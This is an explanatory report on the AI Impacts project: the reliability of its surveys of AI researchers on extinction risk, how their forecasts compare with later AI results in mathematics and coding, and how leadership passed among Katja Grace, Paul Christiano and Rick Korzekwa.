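It is hard to judge from the paper how much such a difference would matter. On the extinction questions, the median answer was 9% among people who had thought more about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. One table shows a far bigger gap, with 71% of the group that had thought more giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Another table puts that group's median for the same outcome at 5%. The tables can't both be right, because if 71% of the group answered above 10%, its median must also be above 10%.

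Other surveys suggest that the exact percentages deserve little trust. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave 0.38%. A related study found that college graduates' estimates of the risk differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of unlikely events.

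The finding that many AI researchers are worried is more reliable than any single percentage. In 2023, 70% of those asked wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49% in 2016. About 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This survey and the 2023 one asked different questions about slowing AI, so their figures don't measure a trend.

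### Forecasts against events

The long-range dates are still in the future, but the dates forecast for some narrower tasks have arrived. In the 2023 survey, about 250 people gave dates for each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. One task was to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Grace and colleagues reported a forecast of even odds that this would be feasible within 27 years, or by about 2050.

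Less than three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The solution came 24 years earlier than the survey's forecast. It also came about four years before the date respondents had given for an AI-written bestselling novel, which they had expected much sooner than a result like this.

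The result may not perfectly match the survey's task. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had some human help. One early success doesn't refute a forecast of a 50% chance by 2050, which allowed some chance of an earlier date, but it suggests that the researchers badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

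Others did the same. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median forecast of December 2035 in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), though that question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake about programming. Its median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems, as the institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

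Some revisions have been towards later dates. Respondents in the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey that AI Impacts compared. They also gave later dates for automating truck driving, surgery and shop work. Respondents in 2016 had expected AI to drive a truck as well as a person by 2027. So it would be a mistake to correct every forecast by making it earlier, especially for physical work.

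In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same institute's panel forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. AI Impacts' respondents had given a date of 2047 in 2023, but for machines that outperform people at every task, including physical ones. Leaving out physical work should make the panel's milestone easier to reach, although comparing AI with top professionals makes it harder. Assuming that the milestone arrives this century also makes the panel's dates earlier. Even so, neither of the panel's medians was earlier than AI Impacts' date, despite more than two years of further progress. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the Navier–Stokes proof.

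## Who led AI Impacts after its founding?

Grace was already the public face of AI Impacts in January 2015, when she introduced its new website. Neither founder seems to have announced a handover. Grant records, staff lists and job announcements show roughly how leadership passed to her, but some important dates remain unclear.

### The grants of 2015

*New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced two grants on 4 July 2015. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, gave $8,700 for work until September. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, gave $49,310 for the following year. This second grant was part of roughly $7 million that the institute was distributing in a contest funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Grace expected the two grants to pay for one part-time researcher until September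 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. The larger grant, about $4,100 a month, could hardly have supported both founders.

Grace's announcement does not name the part-time researcher, but it was probably Grace. The Future of Life Institute's grant page, *AI Impacts*, lists her as primary investigator and does not mention Christiano. The page describes the work of estimating the brain's computing power and searching for sudden jumps in technology. Christiano was still a doctoral student at Berkeley, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015), notes from an interview about the risks of AI.

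The grants show that Grace was responsible for the project's money and research by the middle of 2015. Christiano may still have been contributing, although the grant page doesn't mention him. Funders usually want one person to be responsible for a grant, and he probably worked on the brain estimate, one of the projects the page describes.

### Did Christiano leave for OpenAI?

The dates don't fit the explanation that Grace took charge because Christiano left for OpenAI. OpenAI's founders announced the company in December 2015, five months after Grace announced the grants. Christiano went there as an intern, as MIRI (2016) reported in its June newsletter. OpenAI's *Team update* later listed him among seven former interns who had joined full-time. The update gives no year, but the OpenAI Foundation dates his leadership of alignment research there from 2017, so he probably became full-time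 around the start of that year. By then Kumar (2016) had described AI Impacts as "her project" in *AI Researcher Katja Grace*.

A weaker version of the story could still be true. Christiano may have stopped contributing when he went to OpenAI, leaving Grace, who already ran the project, as the only founder working on it. The last firm sign of his involvement is the January 2015 author line, which lists both founders as current authors, though he probably worked on the brain estimate later that year. By September 2019 AI Impacts was treating him as an outside researcher, so his contributions could have ended at almost any point in between.

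In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed Christiano about why he was relatively hopeful about the arrival of advanced AI, as part of what it called its AI optimism project (Bergal 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*). Christiano was then working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The published transcript lists Asya Bergal under AI Impacts and Christiano under OpenAI's safety team. In 2014 Grace had interviewed him about how to choose research questions, and the two had started a project along similar lines, but by 2019 AI Impacts was collecting his opinions as part of its evidence.

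Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, mainly to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment, as he explained in *AMA*, an online question session that spring. He would probably have left sooner, but a colleague's departure had left him managing the alignment team. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had also left, which gave him less reason to stay. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to pursue the theoretical work. He could have returned to AI Impacts at this point if his job at OpenAI had been the only obstacle. He didn't, which suggests that his interests had moved from forecasting AI to making it safe, though he may have had other reasons for giving up the project years earlier.

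He then moved into government. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) introduced him in April 2024 as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the federal standards agency. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced AI models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. He is now executive director of the Alignment Research Center again and a technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's successor. The biography on his website lists both posts but not AI Impacts, though it is only a few sentences long. In September 2026 he also joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

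Christiano still makes forecasts about the questions AI Impacts was set up to study, but he publishes them elsewhere. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He said these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. Two months later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a higher figure, saying that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task only by 2047, but they answered three years earlier.

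### How Grace and Korzekwa divided the leadership

AI Impacts grew well beyond one part-time researcher. In one week of September 2019, it published posts by Bergal, Rick Korzekwa and Daniel Kokotajlo. All three became primary authors, along with Grace, on the large study of technological jumps.

The extra work changed one of the project's findings. In 2016 Grace told Kumar that nuclear weapons were the only case she and her colleagues could find of substantially more than a hundred years' progress at once. By 2020 the longer search had found ten large jumps, though her 2016 advice not to expect them by default still held.

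AI Impacts also names Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and private donors as supporters, and lists the Center for Effective Altruism and a company called Fathom Computing among its earlier ones. Its donation page gives no amounts or dates. Donors pay MIRI, which earmarks the money for AI Impacts, so the project relies on MIRI to handle its donations as well as to host it.

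Korzekwa ran the organisation for part of this period. He has a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin, where he worked on experimental plasma physics and nonlinear optics, and is now a project manager at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. According to FAR.AI's profile, *Rick Korzekwa*, he "led the organization" at AI Impacts and also researched forecasting, technological progress and the opinions of AI experts. The profile doesn't give his title there or the dates he led it. He was writing for the project by September 2019 and was on its full-time staff in October 2023, so he probably led it mostly between those dates.

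It is roughly accurate to say that Grace has led AI Impacts' research since 2015, but Korzekwa managed the organisation for some of those years. Grace wrote on the AI Impacts blog that she led the expert survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In a September TIME article, Pillay (2024) called her a co-founder who led the research team.

Grace was still involved in AI Impacts in October 2023, when the survey of 2,778 researchers on which she is first author took place. She may have been working part-time, because a page of the AI Impacts wiki last edited on 12 October 2023 doesn't include her among the four full-time staff: Korzekwa, Zach Stein-Perlman, Harlan Stewart and Jeffrey Heninger.

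### A much smaller staff

All four of those people had left by November 2026. That month, AI Impacts' "about" page listed Grace as co-founder and lead researcher, with no other researchers and no director. It also listed two people who provided support, one of them a freelance contractor, and 18 past contributors, with Christiano first and Korzekwa last. The list had no stated order, so Christiano may have come first because he left early or because he was a founder.

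It is unclear when each person left, or why. Money may have been short, since AI Impacts states on its donation page that the project is "not fully funded through 2023", but charities often make appeals like this, and people also leave for work they prefer. The journal version of the 2023 survey, published in 2025, lists AI Impacts as the affiliation of five of its nine authors, including Korzekwa, Stewart and Stein-Perlman. This doesn't establish when they left, because journals often print the place where an author did the work, even if the author has since moved.

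Several of the project's own pages still describe the organisation as it was when it was larger, or at an earlier stage. The wiki's list of four full-time staff is three years old. The warning about funding through 2023 is even older, so donors in 2026 can't use it to judge what the project needs now.

The jobs page is the most confusing. Only one of the present three staff members does research, but a reader might think that the staff had not changed, because the jobs page reports three regular staff and the "about" page also lists three people. The jobs page also says that AI Impacts is not hiring and, a few lines later, that it is accepting applications.

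The jobs page also describes Christiano as "now at the Alignment Research Center". That was true when it was written, some time after the centre opened in 2021, but by April 2024 he was working for the government. In June 2026, MATS's *Paul Christiano*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, still described him as a former head of the centre. By July his own website listed him as executive director, so the jobs page was correct again, apparently by coincidence.

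### What the project has published lately

Even with few staff, AI Impacts has kept working on its surveys. In December 2024 it released a report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines, and the journal article followed in 2025. The surveys are still widely used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists five major surveys of expert opinion, including the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

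As of mid-April 2026, the newest post on the AI Impacts blog was by Grace, dated 31 October 2025. In it she answered common questions about the survey's methods, wanting to clear up misunderstandings before the 2024 survey's results came out. One worry was that people who disliked the questions about extinction had quit partway through, leaving the more anxious respondents to answer them. Grace replied that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 had reached the end.

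She then worked out the worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out and the 5% of the remainder who skipped the later extinction question were the least worried of all. Adding these people at the bottom of the ranking would shift the median to the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. This calculation doesn't account for the 85% of invited researchers who never took the survey, although Grace pointed out that a larger recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of only 4%.

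In that post, Grace promised the 2024 results on researchers' views "soon", but they had not appeared on the blog by mid-April 2026.
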